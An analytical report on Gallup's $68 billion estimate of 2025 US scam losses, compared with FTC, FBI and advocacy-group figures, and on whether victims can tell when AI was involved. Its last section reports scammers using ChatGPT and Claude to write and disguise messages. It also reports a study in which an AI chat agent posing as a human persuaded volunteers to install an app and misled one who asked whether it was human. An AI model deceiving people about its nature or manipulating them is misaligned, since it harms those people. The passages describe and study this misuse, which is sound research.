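This is only a rough check, because the figures of $125 and $2,000 are for all reported scams, not just those on personal victims, and the largest losses may not follow the curve. The result is also sensitive to small changes. If the upper figure had been $1,500 instead of $2,000, the mean would be about $2,700. Even if the curve is right, the costliest 1% of scams, or three people in a group of 300 personal victims, account for about 39% of all the money lost.

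A larger sample would help. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals*, Breen, Herley and Redmiles (2022) surveyed 11,953 people in the US, more than twice as many as Gallup. They also tested whether asking respondents about crimes against people they know could improve the measurement. This gathers information about several people from each respondent, which is useful when victims are rare, but the answers are second-hand.

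To set a baseline for judging how much AI might add to cybercrime, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI. They too preferred large surveys of victims, because complaints to the authorities miss most crimes and economic models depend on heavy assumptions. Using a US academic survey, they estimated individuals' direct losses at about $200 billion a year worldwide.

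World GDP is 3.8 times US GDP. If losses are proportional to GDP, their figure implies about $53 billion for the US, well inside Gallup's interval. The comparison is rough, because their figure includes other cybercrimes and leaves out offline scams. For all cybercrime, including business losses and spending on defence, Lukosiute and colleagues estimate $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that the data are too incomplete to directly detect a gradual increase caused by AI.

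### Money that victims got back

The $68 billion includes money that victims later got back. According to Gallup, the victim recovered nothing in 66% of reported scams. In the rest, the victim got back at least some of the money, but Gallup does not publish how much.

If all of those victims had recovered everything, and large losses were as likely to be recovered as small ones, the net loss would be about $45 billion. But refunds to one or two of the victims who lost the most could reduce the net loss more than refunds to a hundred others. Some people scammed in late 2025 may also still have been waiting for their money when they answered the survey in January or February.

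Victims in the Federal Reserve's survey recovered 44% of their losses, but some of those losses came from debit card thefts that involved no deception, which are probably easier to get refunded. Riek and colleagues found that victims of identity theft involving bank accounts and cards got much of their money back, while victims of scams and extortion got none. If victims in Gallup's survey recovered less than 44% of their losses, their net losses were above $38 billion.

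The estimates by Bera and Morgan leave out much or all of the money victims recovered, so Gallup's $68 billion is most comparable to the Federal Reserve's $100 billion. Trends in recovery and net losses can also differ. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) reports that the share of malware victims who recovered money rose from 52% to 69% in a year, while average net losses did not change for any type of cybercrime.

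Gross losses better measure how much scammers take, while net losses better measure how much poorer their victims end up. A refund eliminates the loss only if the bank recovers the money from the scammer. If the bank pays the refund out of its own funds, it bears the cost, and Riek and colleagues point out that customers then pay through higher prices.

Neither measure includes the time and money people spend dealing with scams or guarding against them. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a study by Anderson, Barton and colleagues for the UK Ministry of Defence, separates direct losses, indirect losses and the cost of defence. Gallup's total covers only direct losses.

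### Whether the total is "at least" $68 billion

Gallup calls its estimate "at least $68 billion" in one part of the report and "roughly $68 billion" in another. It justifies "at least" by saying that the estimate leaves out some losses, such as those from second scams, scams against minors and scams that victims forgot.

These omissions lower the figure, but second scams probably have only a modest effect, because any that respondents left out cost no more than the one they described. If a fifth of personal victims had a second scam that was half as costly on average, the total would rise by about $7 billion. About 600,000 victims may be missing because they described someone else's costlier scam, but at $500 each they would add only $0.3 billion. Minors usually have less money to lose than adults.

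Other errors could outweigh all of this. If respondents in effect reported 14 months of scams as 12, the correct total would be $58 billion. It would be lower still if they exaggerated their losses or described disappointing purchases as scams. Gallup's own interval starts at $33 billion, so the total is better described as "roughly $68 billion" than as a minimum.

Sampling error can make the total too low or too high. Most samples contain too few of the rarest and largest losses, and an occasional sample contains far too many. Suppose that one adult in 100,000 loses $1 million to a scam each year, which would be about 2,700 people and $2.7 billion in losses. About 95% of surveys the size of Gallup's would include none of these people and miss the $2.7 billion completely. Most of the others would include one of them and overstate the total by about $49 billion.

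## Why the estimate is four times the losses reported to the FTC

Gallup's $68 billion estimate is about 4.3 times the $16 billion in fraud losses that consumers reported to the FTC in 2025. Gallup attributes the gap partly to scams that federal agencies never learn of and partly to differences in the kinds of scam each source covers. Its interval of $33 billion to $114 billion means the ratio could be anywhere from about two to seven.

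### What the complaint totals cover

The FTC's total comes from Consumer Sentinel, its complaint database. People can complain to the FTC directly, and nearly 180 other sources supply reports or send people to the FTC's website. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress, lists the FBI, the Postal Inspection Service, Microsoft and Western Union among these sources. It gives 2025 totals of 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses, about half of which came from investment scams.

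Gallup says in an endnote that this total covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, but that seems to be a mistake. According to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026), the FTC's fraud data cover the calendar year, the same period Gallup asked about. Sentinel also received nearly 1.4 million reports of identity theft in 2025, but the FTC counts those separately from fraud, much as Gallup tried to do.

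The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, collects reports of internet crime through its own website. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives 1,008,597 complaints and losses of $20.877 billion, an average of $20,699 per complaint. Many of these complaints don't involve scams in Gallup's sense. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that about 453,000 of them concerned "cyber-enabled fraud", with losses of $17.7 billion. That figure includes IC3's $3 billion for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money. The remaining losses, about $14.6 billion, are close to the FTC's total.

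The two agencies' totals add up to $36.8 billion, but that sum counts some losses twice because IC3 contributes part of its data to Sentinel, the FTC refers some large cases to IC3, and some victims complain to both. AARP also notes the overlap, and describes the FBI's data as limited to internet crime and the FTC's as covering consumer scams more broadly.

No federal agency publishes a combined figure with duplicates removed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a common definition of scams and a government-wide estimate (Bagdoyan's 2026 testimony to Congress, *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*). The FBI disagreed, and the FTC neither agreed nor disagreed.

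### Where victims report scams

Most of Gallup's respondents said that the victim had told someone about the scam, but usually a company.

| Where the victim reported it | Share of reported scams |
|---|---|
| At least one organisation | 79% |
| Bank or other financial institution | 55% |
| Payment app | 25% |
| State or local law enforcement | 18% |
| FTC | 10% |
| Federal law enforcement | 7% |
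| FTC or federal law enforcement | 13% |

The last three rows imply that about 4% of victims went to both the FTC and federal law enforcement. In two-thirds of cases (79% minus 13%), the victim told somebody, but not the FTC or federal law enforcement. Gallup says reports to banks and payment apps usually don't reach the national systems that law enforcement uses to spot patterns.

When Gallup asked why some victims had not reported the scam, respondents said the victim didn't think reporting would get the money back (75%), didn't think it would help stop future scams (64%) or was unsure where to report (58%). These answers appear to come from the 21% of cases in which the victim told nobody, or about 100 respondents, so each percentage could be off by about 10 points. They don't explain why someone who had already called their bank did not also complain to the FTC. Some may have thought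 telling the bank was enough. Others may not have known about the FTC, since 65% of all adults said they would not know where to report a scam that cost them $5,000.

The pessimism about reporting has some basis. Of the victims who reported a scam, 30% were satisfied with the outcome and 53% were dissatisfied. Satisfaction was 34% among those who told a bank and 19% among those who went to the FTC or federal law enforcement, though the 19% figure comes from only 59 respondents.

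### Why 13% of scams can yield a quarter of the money

The $15.9 billion in losses reported to the FTC is 23% of Gallup's $68 billion estimate, even though victims reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. This is possible because people who lose more are more likely to report the scam. The federal reporting rate was 3% for losses under $125, 11% for losses from $125 to $1,999 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more.

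The costliest quarter of scams, roughly those above $2,000, accounts for about 90% of the money. If victims reported 20% of that money and 11% of the rest, the reported share would be:

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 11% = 19%

For the figure to reach 23%, victims would have to report about 25% of the money lost in the costliest group. That is plausible, because the 20% rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, and someone who lost $50,000 is probably more likely to complain than someone who lost $2,000.

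People who lose large sums also have more to gain from reporting. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze money on its way to scammers, and the FTC passes some reports of large losses to that team. In 2024 the team acted on 2,651 incidents and, with the banks' help, froze $469 million of the $651.5 million lost, according to the FTC's report to Congress on older consumers (2025).

Large losses make up an even greater share of the money in complaint data than in Gallup's survey. In 2024, 13% of the people who reported a loss to Sentinel had lost $10,000 or more, and they accounted for 93% of the money. But people aged 60 and over reported a median loss of $900, barely above the $800 that Gallup found for the same age group in 2025. If the likelihood of reporting rose with the size of the loss as steeply as Gallup's rates suggest, the median reported loss should be well above the median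 of all losses. The likelihood may rise less steeply for small losses, or Sentinel may receive many small complaints through other organisations, which Gallup's respondents would not have described as reports to the FTC.

In Sentinel, as in Gallup's data, losses tend to be larger when someone other than the victim reports them. For people aged 80 or over, the median loss was $6,000 in reports filed by someone else, compared with $1,650 in all reports for that age group.

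### Whether the number of reports adds up

If 10% of Gallup's 15.1 million victims complained to the FTC, the agency should have received about 1.5 million reports from people who had lost money. Most of the 3 million fraud reports in Sentinel don't include a loss. In 2024, 38% of the people who reported fraud had lost money, or about 1 million of 2.6 million (FTC, 2025). At the same rate, about 1.1 million of the people who reported fraud in 2025 would have lost money.

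The share can change quickly, and it was only 27% in 2023. Among people aged 60 and over, however, it held steady at 26% in 2024 and 2025. (Rijo gives about 123,000 reports of a loss out of 469,597 for 2025.)

Sampling error could explain the difference between 1.5 million and 1.1 million, because the 10% estimate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But some of the 1.1 million reports came from the FBI, the Better Business Bureau and other contributors, so fewer than 1.1 million victims must have reported directly to the FTC.

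The mismatch is bigger for the FBI. Gallup's finding that 7% of victims reported to federal law enforcement implies about 1.1 million reports, but the FBI's IC3 received 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud. Its complaints of all kinds, including data breaches and extortion, total slightly less than 1.1 million. Some victims may have called a local FBI office or another federal agency instead, but it seems unlikely that more than half did.

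Respondents may have overstated how often victims reported scams. Some may have remembered a bank's fraud form as a government one, or guessed on behalf of someone else in the household. If so, victims report even less often than Gallup found. Alternatively, false positives or misdated scams may have inflated Gallup's count of victims, which would make its estimate of total losses too high as well. The complaint data can't show which error is larger.

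A second possible explanation for the three-quarters of the money missing from the FTC's total is that most victims did not report, even though those who did had lost more on average. If 1.1 million people reported losing $15.9 billion, they lost an average of about $14,000 each, 3.2 times the mean for Gallup's personal victims. On these figures, about 7.5% of victims reported to Sentinel, but they had lost 24% of the money.

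### The FTC's range for 2024

Several organisations have estimated total losses without a new survey, by dividing reported losses by the share of losses they think victims report. The FTC's highest estimate for 2024 is $195.9 billion.

The FTC took its reporting rates from a 2020 study by the economist Devesh Raval, who used records from nine of the agency's law enforcement cases. The records named customers whom the companies had affected, and Raval checked how many of them appeared in Sentinel with a complaint about the same company. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases where the mean loss was below $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. The FTC assumed that the same rates apply to all fraud losses below and above $1,000:

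$154 million ÷ 0.02 + $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $196 billion

Matching records avoids counting people who wrongly remember filing a complaint. But some customers in these cases may never have realised a company had deceived them, whereas Gallup's respondents could describe only scams they knew about. Raval's rates should therefore be lower than Gallup's, even if both are accurate.

The nine cases also say little about large losses, because none had an average loss of $10,000 or more. The FTC's second estimate assumes that everyone who loses that much reports it, while keeping the same rates for smaller losses:

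$154 million ÷ 0.02 + $791 million ÷ 0.067 + $11.8 billion = $31.3 billion

The FTC calls this "very conservative". The two estimates differ only in how they treat the $11.8 billion from people who reported losing at least $10,000. The lower estimate treats it as all such losses in the country, while the higher one treats it as 6.7% of them, which puts the total for these losses at $176 billion.

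The FTC's newer report, from October 2026, estimates that people aged 60 and over lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, according to Rijo. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, quotes the FTC's explanation that "the scale of underreporting, particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

If the mix of large and small losses was the same in 2025 as in 2024, the FTC's two methods would give total losses of about $39 billion or $244 billion, based on the $15.9 billion reported in 2025. Gallup's $68 billion is well inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any other serious estimate.

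### The Consumer Federation's multiplier of 7.1

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates 2025 losses at $148.2 billion by multiplying IC3's $20.877 billion by 7.1. The multiplier comes from the 2017 BJS fraud survey, in which about 14% of victims had reported the fraud to law enforcement (1 ÷ 0.14 = 7.1). The Federation considers this cautious because other studies have found reporting rates of 4% to 5%, which would give multipliers of 20 to 25.

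The $148.2 billion includes losses that Gallup did not try to measure. The Federation applied the multiplier to every kind of internet crime, including business email compromise, which accounts for $21.6 billion, although the 14% describes people and not companies. The Federation's figures for US states and Washington, DC, add up to $134 billion, and the other $14 billion comes from complaints it did not assign to a state, presumably including some from abroad. Applying the same multiplier to cyber-enabled fraud, excluding business email compromise, would give about $104 billion, which is within Gallup's interval.

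The multiplier has two faults, which bias it in opposite directions. One is that the 14% covers reports to any law enforcement agency, including local police, who may not pass them on to IC3. In Gallup's survey, 18% of victims reported to state or local agencies but only 7% to federal ones. Using 7% instead of 14% would double the multiplier to about 14.

But 14% is also the share of victims who reported, and the Federation applied it to money. That works only if someone who loses $200,000 is no more likely to report it than someone who loses $200. Gallup found that victims were about seven times as likely to report a loss of $2,000 or more to federal authorities as one under $125. The median loss in the BJS survey was $200, so its reporting rate mostly describes small frauds, while the losses reported to IC3 come mostly from large ones. The Federation also used the BJS survey's reporting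 rate but not the survey's estimate of total losses, which was only $3.2 billion.

### What Gallup's reporting rates imply

Gallup's results don't support the FTC's assumptions about large losses in either of its estimates. Gallup found a reporting rate of 20% for scams of $2,000 or more, three times the 6.7% assumed in the FTC's $195.9 billion estimate. The FTC's other estimate assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it, but Gallup's rate is too low for that. If losses follow the log-normal curve that fits Gallup's published figures, about 7% of victims lost at least $10,000, and they make up 29% of those who lost at least $2,000. If they had all reported their losses, the reporting rate for scams of $2,000 or more would have been at least 29%.

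Almost all of the money in Sentinel comes from larger losses, so dividing its total by 20% gives a rough estimate of what victims lost:

$15.9 billion ÷ 0.20 = $80 billion

This is a useful check on the $68 billion because it only uses the dollar amounts victims gave Gallup to sort those victims into groups, so a few exaggerated losses would hardly affect it. It is still imprecise, because the 20% comes from roughly 120 respondents and its margin of error allows a total between $57 billion and $133 billion.

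| Estimate | Year | Share of large losses assumed to be reported | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, lower | 2024 | 100% from $10,000 up | $31.3 billion |
| Gallup | 2025 | None needed | $68 billion |
| FTC total divided by Gallup's rate | 2025 | 20% | About $80 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | 14%, as for small losses | $148.2 billion |
| FTC, higher | 2024 | 6.7% from $1,000 up | $195.9 billion |

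The 20% reporting rate may be too high or too low. If respondents overstated how often they reported to federal agencies, as the comparison with IC3 suggests they may have, the total would be higher. A true rate of 15% would give $106 billion. The total would be lower if the reporting rate keeps rising with the size of the loss above $2,000. For example, if victims reported 40% of the money in losses of $10,000 or more, and 20% of the rest, the total would be about $43 billion.

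Gallup's sample is too small to show how often people report the very largest losses. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) says that 6,769 people aged 60 and over told the FTC they had lost $100,000 or more. They were 6% of the older people who reported a loss, but they accounted for 70% of the money lost. If only a fifth of such victims reported their losses, there were about 34,000 in the country, and a survey the size of Gallup's would include fewer than one on average.

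## What victims said about their scams, and what the 12 percent for AI measures

The 472 respondents who reported a scam also described how it began, how the scammer communicated and how the victim paid. According to Gallup, 17% of the scams began with a purchase on a website, 15% with a phone call, 12% with a social media post and 10% with a text message. The margins of error are 3 to 4 points, so phone calls could easily rank first in another sample.

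Some victims contacted the scammer first. A woman who bought fake airline tickets after searching online told Gallup, "I went looking for the scam." Another bought from a sponsored ad on Facebook because she assumed Facebook vetted its advertisers. When a scam began online, the victim was usually on a phone or tablet.

Email accounted for at most 12% of the scams, since it wasn't among the three most common starting points. But when Consumer Reports asked people where the most recent attack or scam attempt against them began, 29% said email, compared with 18% for text or messaging apps, 11% for phone calls and 10% for social media. Most of those people lost no money, so the gap may mean that scam emails are common but seldom work. The answer options probably contribute to the gap too. Aspen Digital's *2025 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* lists the options from the previous year's version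 of the question, and an online purchase isn't one of them. Someone who reached a fake shop through an email would have had to answer "email".

### Channels, impersonation and payment

Many scammers moved their victims from one channel to another, and half of all scams used at least two methods of communication. Phone calls, texts and emails were each used in 45% of scams. Of the scams with a phone call, 70% also involved text messages, so about a third of all scams used both. When Gallup asked which method the scammer used most, 21% of victims said phone calls, 19% texts, 17% emails and 16% direct messages.

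A woman in her 20s, for example, told interviewers that she found a freelance job on LinkedIn and applied after checking that the company had a website and employee profiles. The scammer replied by email, asked her to text from her own number and then interviewed her on Microsoft Teams entirely in writing, so she never saw or heard anyone.

Scammers most often posed as tech support workers (19%), followed by bank or credit union employees (15%), people in government, politics or law enforcement (14%) and financial advisers (13%). A scam can involve more than one false identity. The woman who paid for her cat's surgery first heard from a caller claiming to be from the sheriff's department, who transferred her to the supposed clinic.

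In 49% of the scams, the victim personally sent the money. Payment apps such as Zelle, PayPal and Cash App were the most common method (42%), ahead of credit or debit cards (31%). These two percentages almost certainly refer only to victims who sent money themselves, because otherwise at least 24% of all victims would have used both methods. If so, about one scam in five involved a payment app.

In most of the other cases, the scammer presumably took the money using details the victim had handed over. Victims gave account or personal identification details in 44% of the scams, and their median loss was $500, compared with $350 for those who did not. That gap is weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for the median loss across all reported scams also runs from $350 to $500.

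Gallup found that most victims recovered nothing, whether they had paid by app or by card. But Consumer Reports found that 61% of people who paid by credit card got money back, compared with 45% of those who used a debit card and 15% of those who used a payment app. Its survey included about 800 people who had lost money, even if only temporarily. Judging by its percentages, Gallup's survey included only about 100 victims who paid by app and 70 who paid by card, and it combined credit cards with debit cards. The Consumer Reports figures are therefore a better guide to how much the payment method matters.

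### Hardship and mental health

Nearly half of respondents (46%) said the scam had caused their household moderate or severe financial hardship. The rate was higher in households with incomes below $80,000, which is about the US median.

| Respondents | Severe hardship | Moderate hardship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who reported a scam | 21% | 25% | 46% |
| Household income under $80,000 | 28% | 30% | 58% |
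| Victim recovered all the money | 17% | 21% | 38% |

Gallup's text doesn't give the corresponding total for richer households, but it must be much lower. If 55% of the respondents had household incomes below $80,000, the total for the rest would be about 31%.

Many households struggled even though the median loss was $500. Gallup cites Federal Reserve figures showing that 31% of adults could cover an unexpected expense of at most $500 from savings. One woman in her 60s, who depended on food pantries, said the $100 she lost could have paid for a month's petrol. Another woman paid a fake landlord $1,250 for the first month's rent on a house, and then two more months' rent. This was all the money that she and her ex-husband had saved for the move.

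Refunds often come too late to prevent hardship. A woman living paycheck to paycheck got her money back after three days, but told Gallup that three days could mean a tank of petrol to get to work. The 38% in the table comes from a small group because victims recovered any money in only about a third of the scams.

More people reported emotional harm than financial hardship. Malek Ash reports that 28% of respondents said the scam affected their mental health or wellbeing very negatively and 45% said moderately negatively, a total of 73%. Respondents described their own mental health, even if the victim was someone else in their household. The total was 65% among those who lived with the victim, which implies almost 80% among those who were scammed themselves.

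In the interviews, people often described shame, betrayal and self-blame, regardless of how much they had lost, according to Gallup's press release. Some also became warier of honest businesses. One woman had tried to buy her daughter a necklace and earrings through a fraudulent ad. She later found the same jewellery on Etsy but was afraid to order it.

GASA's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), a survey of 3,110 adults by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, found a lower rate than Gallup, with 59% of victims reporting effects on their mental wellbeing. It counted people who had lost only data as victims, and they may have been less upset than people who lost money. Both surveys relied on victims' own judgement of how the scam had affected them. Gallup had no measure of victims' mental health before the scam, and "moderately negative" could cover both a bad week and months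 of anxiety.

Gallup doesn't report hardship or mental health separately for scams involving AI, so its results can't show whether those scams do more harm than others.

### What Gallup asked about AI

The 12% comes from a list headed "Did the scam include any of the following?" Respondents could say yes to several features of the same scam, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Feature | Share of reported scams | 95% confidence interval | Approximate respondents |
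|---|---|---|---|
| Website collecting financial or personal information | 40% | 35% to 45% | 189 |
| Advance fee | 24% | 20% to 28% | 113 |
| Investment opportunity | 19% | 15% to 23% | 90 |
| Owing money | 17% | 13% to 21% | 80 |
| Technology or computer problem | 17% | 13% to 21% | 80 |
| AI or a deepfake | 12% | 8.6% to 15.4% | 57 |

Gallup did not publish these intervals, but they follow from its margin of error of 5.2 points for the 472 respondents. Scaled to a result of 12%, that margin becomes:

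5.2 × √(0.12 × 0.88) ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5) = 3.4 percentage points

The number of respondents is calculated as 12% of 472. The actual number could be somewhat higher or lower because the 12% is weighted.

AI is harder for victims to identify than the other features in the table. They know whether they paid a fee in advance or heard about an investment, because that is how the scammer got their money. To say whether a scam included AI, they have to judge how the scammer made a voice, picture or message. The woman whose job interview took place in writing could describe every step of the scam without knowing whether a person or a chatbot had typed the questions.

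The wording of the AI item is also uncertain, because it is not among the six questions that Gallup printed. In two other charts, Gallup shortened an answer option and gave the full text, such as the examples of payment apps, in a footnote. The chart that includes AI has no such footnote, so respondents may have seen little more than "AI or a deepfake", without examples or a definition.

If so, people could have understood the item very differently. Some may have said yes only if they had seen a fake video or heard a cloned voice. Others may have counted a product photo that looked computer-generated or an email that read as if a chatbot had written it. Even a scam that sold shares in an imaginary AI company could "include AI."

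A narrower survey item can produce a much lower figure. In the 2025 Consumer Reports survey, 3% of respondents said the scam or attack had used a "deepfake video", according to a list of scam methods reproduced by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That item excludes cloned voices and AI-written messages, which could count under Gallup's item. But the gap between 3% and 12% can't be attributed to wording alone, because the two surveys also asked different people. The 3% is a share of those who had encountered a digital scam or attack, and Aspen Digital reports that only about one in five of them had lost money.

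The answer format may have mattered too. Gallup labels the results in this chart "% Yes" but those in several other charts "% Selected", which suggests that respondents answered yes or no to each feature instead of ticking the ones that applied. People tend to report more items in a yes-or-no format because they have to consider each one.

Gallup doesn't say whether respondents could answer "don't know" about AI, as they could in some of its other questions. Without that option, people who had no idea would have had to guess or leave the item blank. There could have been many of them. In the 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 21% were unsure even where the latest attack or scam attempt against them had begun, and that should be easier to answer than whether it involved AI. (In the 2025 survey, Aspen Digital puts the share at only 5%, but fewer people in that survey said they had encountered an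 attack or scam at all.)

Gallup did not publish a measure of how confident people were in their answers or divide the 12% into voice, video, images and text. The 12% represents about 57 respondents, so a breakdown would have been of little use, since four equal groups would have had about 14 people each.

The main problem with the 12% figure is that respondents decided for themselves whether their scam involved AI. The report says so in an endnote and adds that "the use of AI may be difficult to evaluate or detect", but it does not call 12% an undercount. An RT story, republished by the Philippine Times as *AI and deepfakes driving $68 bn US scam epidemic*, went further and attributed to the survey's authors the view that the figure "may understate the real scale".

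The 12 percent figure could be too low or too high, because victims can be wrong about whether a scam used AI. A victim who doesn't notice a cloned voice lowers the figure, and one who mistakes a human caller for a cloned voice raises it. Gallup wrote that the true lifetime rates of scams were likely higher than its estimates, and it called its total for losses "at least" $68 billion, but it didn't say that its figure for AI was likely too low.

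The AI result appears in the body of Gallup's report but not among its key findings, and neither Gallup's press release nor Malek Ash's article mentions AI.

### What can be calculated from the 12 percent

The 12% applies to the 10% of adults who reported a scam in their household, so 1.2% of all adults, or about 3.2 million people, would say that AI or a deepfake featured in their household's costliest scam of 2025. This is a count of adults in affected households, not of victims.

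To estimate the number of victims, one can apply the 12% to Gallup's 15.1 million:

0.12 × 15.1 million = 1.8 million

This calculation assumes that personal victims said yes to the AI item as often as respondents who described a scam on someone else in the household. Gallup doesn't report the two groups separately. The household respondents may have had less reason to suspect AI, because they weren't on the phone or reading the messages. If they said yes half as often as personal victims, the rate among personal victims would be 15%, or 2.3 million people. But they might also have been quicker to blame AI, perhaps because the victim had told them that nobody could have spotted the fake. If they said yes twice as often, the rate would be about 8.6%, or 1.3 million people.

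Sampling error in the 12% alone gives almost the same range, from 1.3 million to 2.3 million. The best estimate, 1.8 million, is of how many people would say that the scam involved AI, and some of them would be wrong.

The same multiplication doesn't work for money. Gallup did not report losses in AI scams separately, and taking 12% of $68 billion, which gives about $8 billion, assumes that AI scams cost as much on average as other scams. The costliest quarter of scams accounts for about 90% of the money, so the actual losses in AI scams depend almost entirely on how many of them are in that quarter.

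The published results don't show what share of the money was lost to scams described as involving AI. The share would be at most 4% if every one of those scams had cost less than $2,000. It would be about 80% if they had been the costliest 12% of all scams, assuming that losses follow the log-normal curve that fits Gallup's published figures. Neither extreme is likely.

The average loss for the AI group, even if published, would have been too imprecise to be of much use. The 95% confidence interval for the mean loss across all 472 reported scams runs from $2,487 to $10,072. For a group of 57, the interval would be nearly three times as wide, and one very large loss could largely determine the average.

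Even a precise figure for losses in AI scams would not show how much money victims lost because of AI. A scammer might use a chatbot to write an email that would have worked just as well in their own words. To measure the losses caused by AI, researchers would need to know how many of these victims would have kept their money if the scammer had not used AI.

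## Where scammers use AI, and how much of it victims can notice

Scammers can use AI to choose targets, write messages, invent people and companies, keep up conversations and imitate a voice or face. The victim often sees only the result, such as a fluent email or a professional-looking website. Whether respondents could correctly answer Gallup's question about AI therefore depends on how the scammer used it.

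The most direct evidence comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance-baiting, in which a criminal builds a friendship or romance by text message over weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. These 34 are not a random sample, because the researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts. The finding also may not apply to other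 scams, since romance-baiting takes far more writing than, say, running a fake shop.

AI developers can see what scammers type into their chatbots. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish case studies of accounts they have banned. These show how scammers use AI but not how many of them do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the "most notable and novel" ones, not as typical misuse. Scammers who run an AI model on their own computers don't show up in this evidence.

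### Choosing targets and writing messages

Scammers can use AI to help choose whom to contact. Anthropic (2025) lists a case in which a criminal used AI to profile victims from data stolen by malware. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a group, very likely in Nigeria, that asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media ads. Victims see only an ad or a message, so they can't tell how the scammer chose them.

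Writing and translation are the uses that come up most often. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed pasted text into ChatGPT and copied out the answer, for three main purposes:

- To polish a rough draft, for example so that it read like the work of an upper-class professional.
- To translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and French.
- To draft the next reply from the victim's earlier messages.

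OpenAI similarly says that all the scam operations it had banned in 2025 up to October used AI mainly to work faster or at a larger scale, typically by translating, writing messages and producing social media posts. Michael Flossman, who leads one of the company's threat intelligence teams, told reporters that it had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV, a Florida television station. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam, aimed mainly at Eastern Europe, whose operators gave Claude clumsy English and asked for a version that read as if a native speaker had written it.

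This kind of help is very hard for a victim to notice because it removes one warning sign, bad grammar, without adding an obvious new one. Some scammers also hide the signs that remain. OpenAI found operators, likely in Cambodia, who told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many people now associate with AI writing.

### Personas, websites and advertisements

Scammers also use AI to create fake people and documents that make a scam look real. One of the Cambodian operations had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of invented investment experts and employees, then write messages as those characters. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another network in Cambodia that generated images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading screen. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a third group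 posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover money that people had already lost to scams. It used ChatGPT to make a fake New York State Bar Association membership card.

Victims see these things, but scammers could produce most of them without AI. The fake lawyers' profile pictures, for instance, were apparently either AI-generated or copied from real people's social media accounts. A trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a replica investment website cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, source code included. So victims can learn very little from a polished website about whether scammers used AI. This matters for Gallup's results because websites were the most common feature of the reported scams.

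Scammers also used ChatGPT to write ads for a fictitious dating and escort service, in an operation that OpenAI named "Date Bait". They aimed the ads at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI concluded that this targeting, rather than the AI-generated content itself, was probably a key reason people responded.

### Long conversations

Date Bait's ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to the messaging app Telegram, where automated replies alternated with messages from human workers using ChatGPT. A "mentor" later took over and pressed the target for larger and larger payments. The target could easily have thought they were chatting with two people.

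In another case, scammers invited people to join a WhatsApp group where half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing their trades. OpenAI found that the scammers had written all the investors' messages and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one go.

Most romance-baiting conversations still involve a human. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building, while senior staff managed the operation and took the money. In interviews, Gressel and colleagues heard of small trials in which one worker used AI to chat with several victims at once, but nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model. AI prices have fallen since those interviews, so trafficked workers may no longer be cheaper everywhere.

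A typical message may therefore be one that AI wrote and a person sent. Even a victim who knew everything about the scam might be unsure whether it "included AI".

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether people notice when their chat partner is entirely AI. They told 22 volunteers that they were studying how people form relationships online and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent that made typing errors, paused before answering and went offline at night. On the seventh day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners 18%. (The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better.)

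Some volunteers briefly suspected during the week that the AI partner wasn't human, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it. One asked directly and believed the answer. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this mainly to hindsight, as the volunteers reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away.

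But the final question was also much easier than Gallup's. The volunteers knew that exactly one partner was an AI, and they could compare it with a human they had talked to for just as long. Gallup's respondents usually had only one scammer to judge, and no one had told them whether AI was involved. The 91% success rate is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how often victims would recognize AI.

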